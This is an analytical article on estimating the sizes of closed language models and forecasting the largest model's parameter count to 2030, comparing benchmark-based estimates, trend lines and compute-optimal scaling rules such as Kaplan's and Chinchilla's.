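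It is unclear whether the steeper line is the right one. It fits the open models less well, and its 90 percent interval spans a factor of 5.7 either way, compared with 3.0 for the original. But it does better on Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and is one of the few open models close to the frontier in size. Li's first version estimated 3.1 trillion, which is too high by a factor of three, and the reanalysis estimated 0.68 trillion, which is too low by a factor of 1.5. Benjamin and Lawrence warn against treating 1.5 trillion as a confident estimate for GPT-5.5, and they take the size of the drop as evidence that the method is unreliable.

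In a reply to the reanalysis, Li called the criticisms fair, said that AI agents had produced the paper and its code in about four days without any review, and accepted that the method could not yet size closed models reliably. Li also gave estimates under ten combinations of scoring rule and reference models, which ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and from 1.7 to 3.6 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. Li had picked the rule that best fitted the open models, but the two critics had tried a milder penalty for wrong answers that fitted those models even better and gave much lower sizes for the closed ones.

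Li has since revised the paper. The new version does not penalize wrong answers, so no average can fall below zero and the floor has no effect. It also drops 89 faulty questions, which changes the estimates for frontier models by less than 5 percent.

| Model | First version (90% interval) | Reanalysis (90% interval) | Revised version (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion (3.2–29) | 1.5 trillion (0.26–8.3) | 4.7 trillion (1.5–15) |
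| GPT-5 | 4.1 trillion (1.4–12) | 1.3 trillion (0.23–7.6) | 2.0 trillion (0.61–6.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion (1.3–12) | 1.1 trillion (0.20–6.5) | 0.74 trillion (0.23–2.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 trillion (0.58–5.2) | 0.66 trillion (0.12–3.8) | 0.77 trillion (0.24–2.5) |

The revision raised the size estimate for GPT-5.5 and lowered the one for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 went from 1.3 times the estimated size of Opus 4.7 in the reanalysis to more than six times in the revised version. Much of this change probably reflects how readily each model guesses. Without a penalty for wrong answers, a model that always guesses gains some points by luck that it would not get by saying it doesn't know.

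Anthropic's models often refuse to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of the questions in the fifth tier, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 percent and scored far higher overall. The revised method also estimates Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.3 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.8 at only 0.24 trillion, a drop Li attributes to more frequent refusals. Estimates for models that often refuse are closer to minimum sizes.

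All three versions are also untested at the largest sizes. The largest open model used for the revised line has 1.6 trillion parameters, so an estimate of 4.7 trillion is about three times the largest size at which anyone has checked the line. Kimi K3 now makes it possible to check the line at 2.8 trillion.

### Recall of famous texts

Nikolić tests models' memory with texts that appear many times in nearly every model's training data, such as *Hamlet* and the Bible. The model gets 4 to 24 tokens from a random place in a text and has to supply the next word. The test uses 37 famous texts, four obscure ones for comparison and five wordings of each request, for a total of 123,000 prompts per model.

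Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then condenses the hundreds of accuracy figures into one number for each model, z, that best separates the models. Among 19 dense open models, size was close to 41.18 × e^(0.62z) billion parameters. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of two of the actual size.

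Mixture-of-experts models memorize less of these texts than dense models of the same total size, so Nikolić gives only a minimum size for each. The minimum is either half the size the formula gives or the size of the largest dense model that the tested model clearly beats, whichever is larger. The second figure cannot exceed 405 billion parameters because the set included no larger dense model.

The minimums can be far below the true size. For MiMo-V2-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, the method gives 111 billion parameters, but the model has 1 trillion. Nikolić reports that no minimum exceeded the true size in any of 16 open mixture-of-experts models, but one case is doubtful. The minimum for WizardLM-2 8x22B is 151 billion, and the paper lists its true size as 176 billion. That figure is 8 × 22, which counts shared parts more than once. The same multiplication gives 56 billion for Mixtral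 8x7B, whose actual total is 47 billion. The same proportion would give WizardLM-2 about 148 billion, slightly less than its minimum.

For closed models, the method gives a minimum of 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The GPT-4o minimum is compatible with Erdil's estimate of 200 billion, but Li's revised paper puts GPT-4.1 at 2.2 trillion. If that were right, the minimum would be 5 percent of the true size, whereas the lowest share among the open models was 11 percent. Li's figure is probably too high. When GPT-4.1 doesn't answer correctly in Li's hardest tiers, it gives a wrong answer instead of refusing 98 or 99 percent of the time, so scoring without a penalty for wrong answers inflates its result.

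### Carrying the error into a 2030 forecast

A forecast for 2030 is today's size multiplied by a growth factor. If two forecasters agree on growth but start from 1.5 trillion and 9.7 trillion parameters, the ratio between their forecasts stays the same however fast models grow:

| Growth over four years | Starting from 1.46 trillion | Starting from 9.66 trillion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 trillion | 9.7 trillion | 6.6 |
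| Doubling every two years | 5.8 trillion | 39 trillion | 6.6 |
| Doubling every year | 23 trillion | 155 trillion | 6.6 |
| Tripling every year | 118 trillion | 782 trillion | 6.6 |

If size doubles every year, a factor of 6.6 equals 2.7 years of growth. Suppose two forecasters start from GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but their estimates of its size differ by that factor. One would expect a model with 100 trillion parameters in 2032 and the other in 2029. They could seem to disagree about the pace of AI development when they disagree only about the size of one existing model.

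The error gets worse if forecasters also use the doubtful size to measure growth. Suppose they compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-4, which came out three years earlier, and take GPT-4 to have 1.8 trillion parameters. If GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion, size grew more than fivefold, and four more years at that pace gives a forecast of about 90 trillion. If it has 1.5 trillion, size shrank slightly, and the forecast is 1.1 trillion. The two estimates of GPT-5.5's size differ by a factor of six, but the forecasts differ by a factor of about 80. Taking the growth rate from models with published sizes avoids this added error.

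A forecast of the single largest model's size should start from at least 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3. If GPT-5.5 has only 1.5 trillion, it is not the largest model. This minimum reduces the ratio between the highest and lowest starting values from 6.6 to about 3.4.

Li's revised paper estimates the sizes of 97 closed models. Forecasters should be wary of taking the highest estimate, because the largest of so many is likely to be an overestimate. But OpenAI has released models since GPT-5.5 that may be larger. A reasonable starting point for late 2026 is a median of about 4 trillion parameters, with no chance of less than 2.8 trillion and perhaps one chance in ten of more than 10 trillion.

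## Extrapolating from past growth

The simplest way to forecast model size is to plot past sizes against time on a logarithmic scale, draw a straight line through them and extend it. The forecast depends heavily on which models and years the forecaster uses. In the example below, changing only the years moves the forecast for 2030 from 8 trillion parameters to more than 5 quintillion (5 million trillion).

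### The datasets

Epoch AI's collection covers 139 systems from 1952 to 2021. The compilers chose systems they judged notable, mostly because the papers had over 1,000 citations, had won an award, or were treated as seminal in later work. When a paper presented several versions of a model, they usually recorded the main one or the largest. They warned that they had favoured academic papers, English-language papers and models built to test how large a model could be. The last bias probably makes recent growth look faster than it was, because most such models are recent.

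The article estimates growth by eye. Between 2000 and about 2017, model size doubled every 18 to 24 months in all domains. After that, language models doubled in size every 3 to 5 months by one estimate and every 4 to 8 months by another. Those rates imply growth of 2.8-fold to 16-fold a year, too wide a range to forecast from. The article found no jump in 2011–2012, when deep learning took off, so a breakthrough in methods need not change how fast model size grows.

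A year later, Villalobos and colleagues enlarged the collection to 238 systems (237 in their own summary) and fitted lines to it:

| Period and models | Number of models | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | Variation in size explained by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2018, all | 109 | 0.1 | 40 months | 62% |
| 2018–2022, all | 129 | 0.9 | 4 months | 31% |
| 2018–2022, below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 0.5 | 8 months | 25% |
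| 2018–2022, above 70 billion parameters | 27 | about 0 | none | 0% |

Model size grew by about seven orders of magnitude from the 1950s to 2018. Language models then grew by another four by 2022, according to the summary, or five, according to the paper's abstract. The two figures probably measure different things, since the models in the 2018–2022 fit range from 30 million to 2 trillion parameters, or 4.8 orders of magnitude, but the fitted line rises by only 3.6 in four years. Vision models grew more moderately after 2018, and growth in game-playing systems slowed.

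### The parameter gap

From 2020 onwards, the dataset contains many models below 20 billion parameters and many above 70 billion, but very few in between. Derek Jones, who writes the blog Shape of Code, noticed this first, and Villalobos and colleagues called it the parameter gap.

The gap changes what the 0.9 figure means for forecasters. Models above the gap were not growing, and models below it were growing at 0.5 orders of magnitude per year. The combined line is steeper than the line for either group because the large models appear only from 2020 and pull up its late end. Much of the measured growth was therefore a single jump, and anyone who extends the line assumes that similar jumps will keep happening. Villalobos and colleagues preferred treating the models as two groups, though they warned that splitting so few models by both date and size risked overfitting.

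They also tested whether the gap could be chance. They assumed that size follows an exponential trend with random scatter, simulated 238 models on the real dates 10,000 times, and measured the widest gap each time. The probability of a gap as wide as the real one was around 1 in 100,000, which is too small for 10,000 runs to measure directly. With language models alone, it was 2 percent, which is much weaker evidence against chance, especially since Jones had spotted the gap before anyone tested it.

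They considered five explanations:

- **Special hardware.** Jones suggested that very large models justify a purpose-built system such as a supercomputer. But developers on both sides of the gap had mostly used processors that anyone could rent.
- **Memory for training.** One machine with 8 or 16 processors could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Anything larger had to be split across machines, which took a lot of engineering however large the model was, so a developer who did that work might as well go far beyond 20 billion. Villalobos and colleagues were confident that this threshold existed, but the practitioners they wrote to had not mentioned it as a major factor.
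- **Memory for running the model.** A single processor could hold 20 billion parameters but not 40 billion. EleutherAI, a research collective, gave this as its reason for stopping at 20 billion. However, Meta also wanted wide access for its OPT-175B, which needed 16 processors.
- **Unequal budgets.** Companies could afford large models and universities could not. This does not explain why the companies, which also built many small models, built almost none of middling size.
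- **Competition with GPT-3.** GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model. Developers who wanted to beat it had to build something bigger or find a better method, and everyone else worked on other problems, such as Arabic or Japanese text, with small models.

Villalobos and colleagues found the last explanation the best supported, although Word2vec, a 2013 language system, was also ten times larger than its predecessors and no gap followed. If they are right about GPT-3, one well-funded developer can shift the whole trend with a single model, and no line fitted to earlier data would predict the shift.

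By 2022 the gap had shrunk from an order of magnitude to about half of one, and they expected it to disappear within a couple of years.

### Fitting a line

A forecaster first chooses which models to include. Epoch AI's current database has several categories. Its "notable" models advanced the state of the art or meet criteria such as citations, users or historical importance. Its "large-scale" models used over 10²³ FLOP of training compute, and its "frontier" models were in the top ten by training compute when they came out. A forecaster could instead use only models from a single domain, such as language, or only record holders, which were larger than every earlier model.

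A trend line fitted to all notable models predicts the size of a typical one, so a forecaster who wants the largest must also estimate how far above the line it will be. The rules for selecting notable models also affect the forecast, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) warns about Epoch AI's selection in a forecast of training compute. Fitting the line only to record holders addresses the question directly, but there are few of them. The choice of measure can greatly change the estimated growth rate. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of open-model downloads, the mean size of downloaded models rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20 billion in 2025, or almost fivefold a year. A few enormous models raised that mean, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, or about 12 percent a year.

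Forecasters must also choose the window, the span of years to fit. A long window includes more models and averages out chance variation but may mix periods with different growth rates, while a short one follows recent conditions but can make one jump look like a trend. Forecasters can test for a change in the trend instead of judging by eye. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* tested the trend in compute and found that curves with a sudden change or ever-accelerating growth were not reliably better than a simple exponential. The fits by Villalobos and colleagues suggest that parameter counts have grown less regularly.

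The forecaster then fits

y = a + b × t

where y is the base-10 logarithm of size, t the year and b the growth in orders of magnitude per year. The usual method, least squares, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. This gives

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages of t and y. The prediction interval for a future year t₀ is the height of the line in that year, plus or minus

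k × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²)

Here n is the number of models, s is their typical distance from the line, and k is a multiplier that depends on n and on how wide an interval the forecaster wants. For a 90 percent interval and eight models, k is 1.94. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of individual models, 1/n accounts for error in the line's height, and the last term accounts for error in its slope. The last term grows quickly as t₀ moves away from the data.

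### The same models in different windows

The following eight models, one per year, were among the largest language models of their time. The sizes of BERT and T5 come from a list of record holders in Sawtell-Rickson's *How Language Models Have Scaled* (2025). No model is given for 2023 because the only figure for GPT-4's size comes from a leak.

| Year | Model | Parameters (billions) | Logarithm |
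|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | BERT | 0.34 | −0.47 |
| 2019 | T5 | 11 | 1.04 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 | 2.24 |
| 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 2.72 |
| 2022 | PaLM | 540 | 2.73 |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 2.83 |
| 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 3.00 |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 3.45 |

Fitting a line to each window gives these forecasts:

| Window | Growth per year | Forecast for 2030 | 90% prediction interval |
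|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2026 | 2.4-fold | 180 trillion | 1.3 trillion to 25 quadrillion |
| 2018–2022 | 6.4-fold | 5.5 quintillion | 160 trillion to 2 × 10²³ |
| 2020–2026 | 1.4-fold | 7.8 trillion | 1.8 to 35 trillion |

The highest forecast is about 700,000 times the lowest. The 2018–2022 line rises by 0.81 orders of magnitude a year, close to the 0.9 that Villalobos and colleagues found with 129 models. The small sample therefore does not explain the line's implausible forecast.

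The errors of the long window's line form a pattern that random scatter rarely produces. BERT falls far below the line, the models from 2020 to 2022 all lie above it, and every model since 2024 is below it again. The points follow a curve that flattens, and the line already overshoots in 2026, where it gives 5.6 trillion parameters, twice the size of Kimi K3. The window from 2020 fits better, with errors that follow no clear pattern, and is the best of the three for forecasting. Its interval is still too narrow, because the formula assumes that growth will stay on the same line until 2030.

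The interval for the 2020–2026 forecast should start no lower than 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is also above the trend line, which is at 1.9 trillion in 2026. A forecaster who thinks this gap reflects a lasting change should apply the growth rate to Kimi K3's size instead, which gives 11 trillion in 2030.

A longer window gives a higher figure. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) fitted Epoch AI's data from 2010 onwards and found that parameter counts roughly doubled every year. Doubling Kimi K3's count four times would give 45 trillion. Sawtell-Rickson's list also implies a doubling every year from GPT-3 to 2025, but only because it ends with a guess of 6 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which is higher than any of the estimates described above for the later Opus 4.7.

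### How one early model can flatten the trend

The eight models do not include early mixture-of-experts models such as M6-10T, which had 10 trillion parameters in 2021. Replacing Megatron-Turing NLG with M6-10T lowers the growth rate for 2020–2026 from 42 percent a year to 15 percent, and the forecast for 2030 from 7.8 trillion parameters to 2.9 trillion.

Each model's influence on the slope b is proportional to its distance in time from the middle of the window. An unusually large model near the start raises that end of the line and lowers the other, and it lowers the forecast more the further the forecaster extends the line. The same model in the middle of the window would raise the whole line slightly without tilting it.

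Fitting only record holders makes the problem worse. If M6-10T is included, the list of record holders ends in 2021, because no later language model with a published size has exceeded it, and the fit leaves out five years of data. A forecaster can measure how much the trend depends on M6-10T by drawing many random samples from the full set of models, fitting a line to the record holders in each, and comparing the growth rates from samples with and without M6-10T.

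### A forecast from 2022, checked in 2026

In early 2022 a forecaster had good published support for assuming tenfold growth a year. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) gave that rate for the leading language models, and *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022) stated that size had grown "10x per year for the last several years". *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) later gave a higher historical rate of 410-fold every two years, or about 20-fold a year. A natural starting point was Google's PaLM from April 2022, which CSET's *Scaling AI* lists as the largest publicly known dense model, with 540 billion parameters. At tenfold growth a year from there, the largest model would have 5.4 quadrillion parameters in 2026.

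The forecast is 1,900 times the size of Kimi K3. Some closed models may be larger than K3, but they are still far smaller than the forecast. Elon Musk's statements imply about 3 trillion parameters for the base model of Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). The highest current figure is an industry estimate of about 8 trillion for Anthropic's Mythos 5, which 虎嗅网's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026) attributes to the Financial Times. The forecast is 675 times that estimate.

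Neither the starting value nor the definition of a model can explain the miss. PaLM's size was public, and starting from one of the larger mixture-of-experts models would have made the forecast worse. Even the 174-trillion-parameter BaGuaLu, which this count would normally exclude, is 31 times too small. The assumption that failed was that the growth rate would continue. Other rates, starting from the same 540 billion, would have given these results:

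| Assumed growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast ÷ Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | *AI and Memory Wall* | 91 quadrillion | 32,000 |
| 10-fold | *DeepSpeed-MoE* | 5.4 quadrillion | 1,900 |
| 7.9-fold | Villalobos and colleagues, all models, 2018–2022 | 2.1 quadrillion | 770 |
| 3.2-fold | Villalobos and colleagues, below the gap | 54 trillion | 19 |
| 2-fold | Our World in Data, since 2010 | 8.6 trillion | 3.1 |
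| None | Villalobos and colleagues, above the gap | 0.54 trillion | 0.2 |

The two most accurate growth rates come from the longest window and from the models above the gap. Our World in Data fitted the doubling rate to data up to 2024, so it benefits from hindsight. The flat trend above the gap was already available in July 2022, and its forecast was within a factor of about five of the true value. A forecaster looking only at the largest models would have noticed that they had stopped growing.

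*DeepSpeed-MoE* also warned that developers could no longer get better models just by making them bigger, reporting that Megatron-Turing NLG had taken three months to train on over 2,000 processors. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* put hardware improvement at tenfold in four years. At that rate, a dense model 10,000 times larger, trained four years later, would have needed about 1,000 times as many processors, or over 2 million, to finish in the same three months on the same amount of text.

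Developers greatly increased training compute but used little of the increase to make models larger. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is about 600-fold in four years. Over roughly the same period, the total parameter count of the largest published model rose about fivefold from PaLM to Kimi K3, while active parameters fell from 540 billion to 104 billion.

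Erdil gives four reasons for the change. After Chinchilla, developers chose smaller models and more training data. ChatGPT then brought in so many users that the cost of running a model began to matter as much as the cost of training it, which favoured small models trained for longer. Developers also learned to train small models to imitate large ones, and reasoning models had to produce long chains of reasoning quickly and cheaply. The shift after Chinchilla was a one-time correction, and Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking.

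### The present growth rate

Epoch AI's dashboard, last updated in November 2026, gives growth rates for compute, chips and capabilities but not for parameters. The closest substitute is Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which used Epoch AI's data from February 2026 and found that reported sizes had stayed near 1 trillion parameters for three years. Stanford HAI says this probably understates real growth because the data don't include the sizes of the leading closed models.

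The market research firm Omdia estimated that frontier models had grown by only about 5 percent a year since 2021, after growing more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021, as Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reported in April. The low figure may partly reflect a high starting point. Google's Switch, a mixture-of-experts model from January 2021, had 1.6 trillion parameters, the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026. Growth between those two models was therefore zero, whereas starting from GPT-3 gives about 45 percent a year.

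Published sizes have risen faster since then. Kimi K3 is 2.8 times the size of Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. Other developers plan larger models. 虎嗅网 reports that DeepSeek is training a model with about 2 trillion parameters and plans to reach 8 trillion, that ByteDance is training one that may have up to 10 trillion, and that Alibaba is aiming for 5 to 10 trillion. Musk said in April 2026 that models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters were in training.

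If one of these developers releases a 10-trillion-parameter model by the end of 2027, the largest published size will have grown about 2.3-fold a year since Kimi K3. Forecasters have reason to give such plans less weight, though, because they can slip. Musk announced Grok 5 in November 2025 as a 6-trillion-parameter model due in early 2026, but the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) reported in December 2026 that it was still unreleased.

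The evidence supports a current growth rate between 1.4-fold and 2-fold a year. The lower figure comes from published sizes since 2020, and the upper one from the trend since 2010, with some support from developers' plans. Extrapolating from Kimi K3 at these rates gives 11 trillion and 45 trillion parameters in 2030.

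## Deriving size from training compute, data and running costs

A forecaster can predict how much compute developers will use for training and then work out how large a model they would build with it, instead of extending the trend in size. Training compute has grown more steadily than parameter counts, and converting it to size also reduces errors. Under the usual rule, size grows with the square root of compute, so a compute forecast that is ten times too high makes the size forecast only 3.2 times too high. The weak point is that this rule assumes developers divide their compute between larger models and more data in a particular way.

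### Two conversion rules

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so the same compute can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. A model that is too small soon stops improving, and one that is too large is trained on too little text to learn much. The compute-optimal size lies between these extremes and gives the lowest loss for that amount of compute.

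Kaplan and colleagues looked for this size by training transformers with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Large models learned more from each token than small ones, so the best plan was to train a large model and stop long before it had learned all it could. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.73, so with ten times as much compute, the best model had 5.4 times as many parameters but trained on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

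"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) estimated that its scaling rule would break down at around 10²⁴ FLOP and 1 trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. Beyond that point, the predicted loss would be lower than a model could reach with the few training tokens the rule allotted. Developers have since used hundreds of times that much compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best size in three ways:

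1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and recorded which size had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.50.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of several sizes with each, and drew a curve through the losses to find its lowest point. The power was 0.49.
3. They fitted all the losses with one formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Here E is the loss that no model can avoid, the second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data. The power was 0.46.

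Under the first method, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and one with 10 trillion needs 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Both have about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio forecasters usually remember from the paper.

The third result is the least secure. Hoffmann and colleagues gave it an interval of only 0.454 to 0.455, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed their data, disputed the intervals. The corrected fit gives a power of 0.51. The difference between 0.46 and 0.51 matters a great deal when a forecaster extrapolates to much larger budgets. The table applies each rule to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the compute of the largest known training run, and to 2 × 10²⁹, a common projection for 2030. The first row uses N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73, a formula for Kaplan's rule from *On the Origin of Algorithmic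 Progress in AI* (2025).

| Rule | Power of compute | Size at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Size at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 111 trillion | 8.8 quadrillion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, third method as published | 0.46 | 0.9 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, third method corrected | 0.51 | 2.3 trillion | 50 trillion |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 0.50 | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion |

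A forecaster who still used Kaplan's rule would expect a model about 200 times larger than the one implied by 20 tokens per parameter. The larger model would have over 2,000 parameters for every training token.

### Why the two rules differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it during training. Kaplan and colleagues had set it to fall over a long run of fixed length, so models whose training stopped early missed the benefit of the low rate at the end.

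Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with over 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's set-up and got a power of 0.84 on one of their two datasets. (Kaplan's own raw result was 0.88, before an adjustment that brought it down to 0.73.) Then they changed one thing at a time:

- **Counting the last layer.** Kaplan and colleagues had left out the computation in the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for each possible next token. This layer accounts for about 10 percent of the work in their larger models and about 90 percent in the smallest. Including it lowered the power to 0.71.
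- **Shortening the warm-up.** Training starts with a period in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model, so small models had to train for longer than was efficient just to get past it. A warm-up in proportion to model size lowered the power to 0.60.
- **Tuning each model separately.** Choosing the learning rate and the amount of text per training step to suit each size lowered the power to 0.50.

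Hoffmann's explanation was that the learning rate had been lowered over the wrong period, but correcting this reduced the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The final result of 0.50 came from training without lowering the learning rate at all.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers. This hardly matters in a large model, but the table makes up half of a model with about 20 million parameters. When Pearce and Song applied Hoffmann's formula to models of Kaplan's sizes and left out the table, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave 0.49 with the table counted and 0.74 without it.

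The two papers disagree about how much of the gap comes from counting and how much from poor tuning of small models. Forecasters don't need to settle this, because both papers treat the high power as an artefact of small experiments and put the true value close to 0.5. Both still rely on models far smaller than the ones being forecast. Hoffmann's second method stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 67 million times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that the best size grew slightly more slowly at their highest budgets, and warned that they might be overestimating the best size for large models.

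### Converting compute for a dense model

With 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20N. Putting this into the compute formula gives

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N = √(C/120)

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing by 120 gives 4.2 × 10²⁴, whose square root is about 2 trillion parameters. A model of that size would need 41 trillion training tokens. The estimate looks close to the 3 trillion parameters that Musk's statements imply for Grok 4's base model, but this is partly luck, because the formula is for dense models trained without reinforcement learning, and Grok 4 does not fit that description.

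The compute figure for 2030 comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. The paper examined supplies of power, chips and data and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. For that much compute, the formula gives a model with 41 trillion parameters trained on 816 trillion tokens.

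A forecaster can also convert growth in compute into growth in size. Epoch AI finds that the compute used for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold, and recommends four- to fivefold as the baseline for forecasts. If size grows as the square root of compute, a dense model should grow 2- to 2.2-fold a year, or 16- to 25-fold over four years. Under Kaplan's rule, fivefold annual growth in compute would mean 3.2-fold annual growth in size, or 110-fold over four years.

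The rule has overestimated recent growth. Training compute rose 600-fold in the four years after PaLM, which under the rule should have made models about 25 times larger. But the largest published model grew only fivefold in total parameters, and its active parameters fell. Developers considered more than getting the lowest loss from their training compute when they chose a size.

### Training small models on more data

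The compute-optimal size leaves out the cost of running the model after training. A model takes about 2N operations for every token it processes or generates, so a smaller model saves money whenever it is used. A developer who expects many users is better off training a model below the compute-optimal size on more data, a practice known as overtraining.

Hoffmann's formula estimates how much more training data a smaller model needs to match a larger one's loss. With the corrected constants that Pearce and Song list (A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366), a dense model with 1 trillion parameters needs 112 trillion training tokens to match one with 2 trillion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model takes 40 percent more compute, an extra 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it uses 2 trillion fewer operations for each token it processes for users. These savings offset the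 extra training compute after about 96 trillion tokens, or just over three months at 1 trillion tokens a day.

Halving the size again, to 0.5 trillion parameters, gives a much worse trade-off. Reaching the same loss would take 1.2 quadrillion tokens and over seven times the original training compute. Below about a third of a trillion parameters, no amount of data would be enough. Lower running costs can therefore justify a model perhaps two or three times smaller than optimal, with no loss of quality. Developers who go smaller still accept a somewhat worse model because it is cheaper to run.

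Many have done so. Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* gives the ratio for open-weight models up to July 2025, and the published figures for DeepSeek-V4 extend the list:

| Model | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 39 | 39 |
| Hunyuan-Large (2024) | 135 | 18 |
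| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 400 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 484 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 2,460 | 113 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 670 | 21 |

Meta trained the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on almost the same amount of text, so the smaller one has a far higher ratio of text to parameters. Developers commonly do this within a family of models. A forecaster interested in the largest model should therefore take the ratio from the largest models, because an average over all models would be too high.

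To allow for overtraining, replace 20 with the number of tokens per active parameter, r:

N = √(C/6r)

At 400 tokens per active parameter, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP gives 9 trillion active parameters instead of 41 trillion. If the ratio keeps rising, active size also grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of data to active parameters rose 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. If compute grows fivefold a year and the ratio 3.1-fold, active size grows by a factor of √(5/3.1) a year, or only 27 percent. This largely explains why active sizes have hardly grown.

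The ratio cannot rise at that rate for long, because data would have to grow almost fourfold every year. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that developers will have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, after allowing for repeated use of the same text and for images, audio and video. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at 400 tokens per active parameter needs 3.7 quadrillion tokens. If the supply is near the low end of the estimate, even a dense model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would run short. A shortage of data would increase model size, because developers could make the model larger to use the remaining compute.

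### Sparse models

The total size of a mixture-of-experts model can't be inferred from its training compute, because idle experts add parameters but little compute. Two recent papers help forecast the number of idle experts.

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) concludes that developers should increase data and active parameters together as compute grows, much as for dense models. Adding experts mainly shifts the loss curve by a constant factor rather than changing its slope, so the square-root rule should still hold for active parameters.

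*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted a version of Hoffmann's formula with extra terms for sparsity, the share of parameters not used for each token. The fitted formula predicted the loss of larger models, which were left out of the fit, to within half a percent. At all five compute budgets, greater sparsity raised the best total size, lowered the best active size and reduced the loss. If compute were the only cost, developers would keep adding experts and reducing the number of parameters used for each token.

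The table of open models suggests a simple way to put numbers on this. The largest mixture-of-experts models have close to 20 tokens per *total* parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues found for dense ones. Nothing in the scaling laws requires this, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash is far from it, but as a description of the largest models it works well. It means that

C = 6 × active × 20 × total = 120 × active × total

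The dense formula √(C/120) then gives the geometric mean of the total and active parameter counts. If S is the ratio of total to active parameters, the total is the dense answer times √S, and the active count is the dense answer divided by √S. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for which the dense answer is 284 billion parameters. Its S is 33, so the method gives 50 billion active and 1.6 trillion total parameters, compared with the actual 49 billion and 1.6 trillion. For Kimi K2, the method gives 28 billion active and 0.9 trillion total, compared with the actual 32 billion and 1 trillion.

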